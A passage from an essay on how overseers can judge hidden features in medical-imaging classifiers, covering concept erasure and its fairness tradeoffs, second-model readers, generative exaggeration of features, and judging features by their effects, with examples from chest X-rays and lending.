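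Newer erasure methods may leave less of a concept behind. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports an attempt to erase gender from representations of short biographies. Afterwards, three kinds of flexible classifier identified gender with 54% to 57% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. Profession could still be predicted from the representations with 73% to 75% accuracy. On a second dataset, one classifier still beat the equivalent baseline by about seven percentage points. Even when a classifier fails to recover the erased information, another could still succeed.

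### When erasure succeeds

Complete erasure can itself do harm, as Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, show. Suppose a disease affects 40% of one group and 10% of another. If nothing in the network's internal states differs between the groups, the network must flag the same share of each, say 25%. It then misses at least 15 of every 100 people in the first group and wrongly flags at least 15 of every 100 in the second. In general,

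e₁ + e₂ ≥ |π₁ − π₂|

where e is each group's error rate and π is how common the disease is in that group. Here the two error rates must add up to at least 30%.

On a Dutch dataset, Parikh and colleagues reduced the AUC for recovering a person's group from 0.77 to 0.52, which is close to guessing. The difference between the groups' error rates rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the AUC for the task itself fell from 0.90 to 0.71. These figures are more extreme than the original data would give, because the researchers had widened the underlying difference between the groups by dropping half the positive cases from the group that had fewer.

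Their results for chest X-rays were better. On two diagnoses, the difference in error rates between men and women fell from 0.10 and 0.09 to 0.05, though some information about sex remained and the risk estimates became less comparable between the two groups. Parikh and colleagues suspect that erasure helped in earlier studies because it was incomplete. They recommend the milder aim of making the groups look alike only among people with the same true answer. On the Dutch data, this kept the difference in error rates at 0.03 and the task AUC at 0.89.

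An overseer should therefore judge an erasure by its effect on the decisions, not by how little information is left, as Sutariya and Petersen's results with blacked-out X-rays already suggested.

### A second model as reader

Another program might be able to detect a feature that people can't see. The hospital could train a second model on X-rays that the network has marked for feature 31 and have it sort new ones. The network already supplies these labels, but a second model that works from the X-rays alone would still work after the developer replaces the network and the old feature disappears. The hospital could then find out whether the new version treats the same X-rays differently. And if the network's label for a scan differs from the second model's, the hospital knows that something about that scan is unusual.

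The overseer can measure the reader's accuracy by counting its errors on labelled X-rays that it has never processed. This responds to the objection that the overseer now has to trust two opaque models instead of one. In the same way, a hatchery owner who couldn't sex a chick could still find out how often the sexer was wrong.

High accuracy can be misleading for rare features. Suppose a feature is active on 200 of 10,000 X-rays, and the reader is right 95% of the time whether it is active or not. The reader correctly marks 190 X-rays and wrongly marks 490 of the other 9,800, so only

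190 / (190 + 490) ≈ 28%

of the marked X-rays have the feature. That may be good enough for following trends, if the overseer corrects for the known error rates, but not for deciding a single case.

A reader's failure is also hard to interpret. After Askari and Golnari's erasure, an overseer with only the linear classifier would have thought most of the information about sex was gone from RAD-DINO, when the flexible one could still recover nearly all of it. But a flexible reader may succeed because of its own learning capacity, not because the information is well organised in the network. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* describes a common check, which is to train the same reader on random labels and see how much worse it does.

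Finally, if a reader passes a test on the network's own labels, that shows only that it agrees with the network, as it would if a person passed. Two other tests are possible without anybody having to recognise the feature themselves. Testing the reader on X-rays from elsewhere may expose a fault it shares with the network, such as a reliance on one hospital's scanner, and the later scans can be used to check whether the feature helps to find fractures.

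### Exaggerating the difference until people see it

Another option is to make the difference bigger. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, did this with an image generator for eight medical tasks, using photographs of eyes and retinas as well as chest X-rays. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier, for example to detect low haemoglobin from a photograph of the outer eye.
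2. Train a generator to recreate the photographs so that the classifier gives the copies the same answers as the originals. This forces the generator to reproduce whatever the classifier responds to.
3. Change the generator's internal settings one at a time, and keep those that most often shift the classifier's output by a large amount in a consistent direction.
4. Show a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists the same picture with each setting turned up and down.

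The pictures showed several signs that doctors already knew, such as the spokes of a cataract and the widened retinal veins of smokers. For low haemoglobin, one setting made the eyeliner thicker and darker and made the classifier more likely to identify the person as female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the panel concluded that the classifier had probably learned to associate make-up with the patients most at risk.

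Lang and colleagues also studied a classifier that predicted whether a patient was Black from a chest X-ray, with an AUC of 0.961. Its score for "Black" rose when the bones stood out more, and fell when the upper lungs were larger or the collarbones sat higher. The panel thought the lung and collarbone differences probably reflected medical care or how the X-rays were taken, and warned against assuming a biological cause for the more prominent bones. These three features are the closest thing so far to a list of what radiologists might look for, but Lang and colleagues offer them as hypotheses and did not test whether anyone could use them to sort ordinary X-rays.

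Altering a picture and watching the classifier's output is an experiment on the classifier, provided the generator changes only the intended feature. It doesn't test anything in patients, so it can't show what causes a disease, as Lang and colleagues stress. The method also needs a large collection of similar pictures, and exaggerating a feature strongly can produce unrealistic ones.

In some cases the experts could see the change in an animation but couldn't clearly describe or explain it. This still falls short of recognising the feature, because noticing a change between two versions of one picture is much easier than judging a single unaltered picture.

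There is evidence that exaggeration can help people make that step. In *L-WISE* (2024), novices learned visual categories from pictures that a model had selected for difficulty and altered to bring out the category. When tested on unaltered pictures, they were 33% to 72% more accurate than people who learned without this help. The tasks included microscope images of tissue and close-up photographs of skin. Because the reported gain combines selection with alteration, it doesn't show how much the exaggeration contributed. People can also learn these categories without a model, though with difficulty, so we don't know whether the method would work for a pattern that nobody has ever seen. An overseer who tries it with feature 31 should finish with a recognition test on ordinary X-rays.

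### Judging a feature by its effects

The strongest objection to this counting is that it can't show whether a classifier should use a feature. The eyeliner is more worrying than the snow behind the huskies, because make-up probably helped the classifier on the photographs in its dataset. An audit like the hospital's might have found that removing the feature made the answers worse and recommended keeping it, whereas the panel saw the problem as soon as they saw the eyeliner.

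One reply is that people often judge a thing by its effects without knowing how it works. They took aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Doctors generally avoid giving it to children because of its link with Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness whose mechanism is still not fully understood. Switching off feature 31 for children is the same kind of rule, a restriction that the records justify but nobody can fully explain.

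Recognising a concept would not settle every question about effects either. Parikh and colleagues show that when a condition is more common in one group, a program generally can't both flag the same share of each group and make equally few mistakes in each. An overseer has to choose between these aims even when the feature is as easy to recognise as snow.

But the comparison with drugs fails in several ways. Aspirin will be the same substance next year, and a chemist can check that it is. Feature 31 may respond to something different once the hospital buys a new scanner, so its record can go out of date without warning. Monthly counts will reveal some of these changes, but only after the feature has affected patients.

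A patient who takes aspirin also usually accepts the risk for their own benefit. A lender's model may refuse an applicant based on an unseen feature because using that feature makes its decisions more accurate on average. This benefits the lender and perhaps other borrowers, but the applicant never agreed to the trade.

Some grounds for a decision are also unacceptable however accurate they are, and the lender's feature would be one of them if it turned out to track religion. An overseer can test an unseen feature against any characteristic in the records, which could have revealed the eyeliner's link with sex. But most lenders don't record religion, so their overseers could not use this test to find a link with it.

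Wrist X-rays largely avoid these difficulties, because the patient and the hospital both want the right answer and a later scan can reveal it. By contrast, a lender could show a refused borrower that the feature improves its decisions overall, but could not tell her what in her application to correct or dispute.
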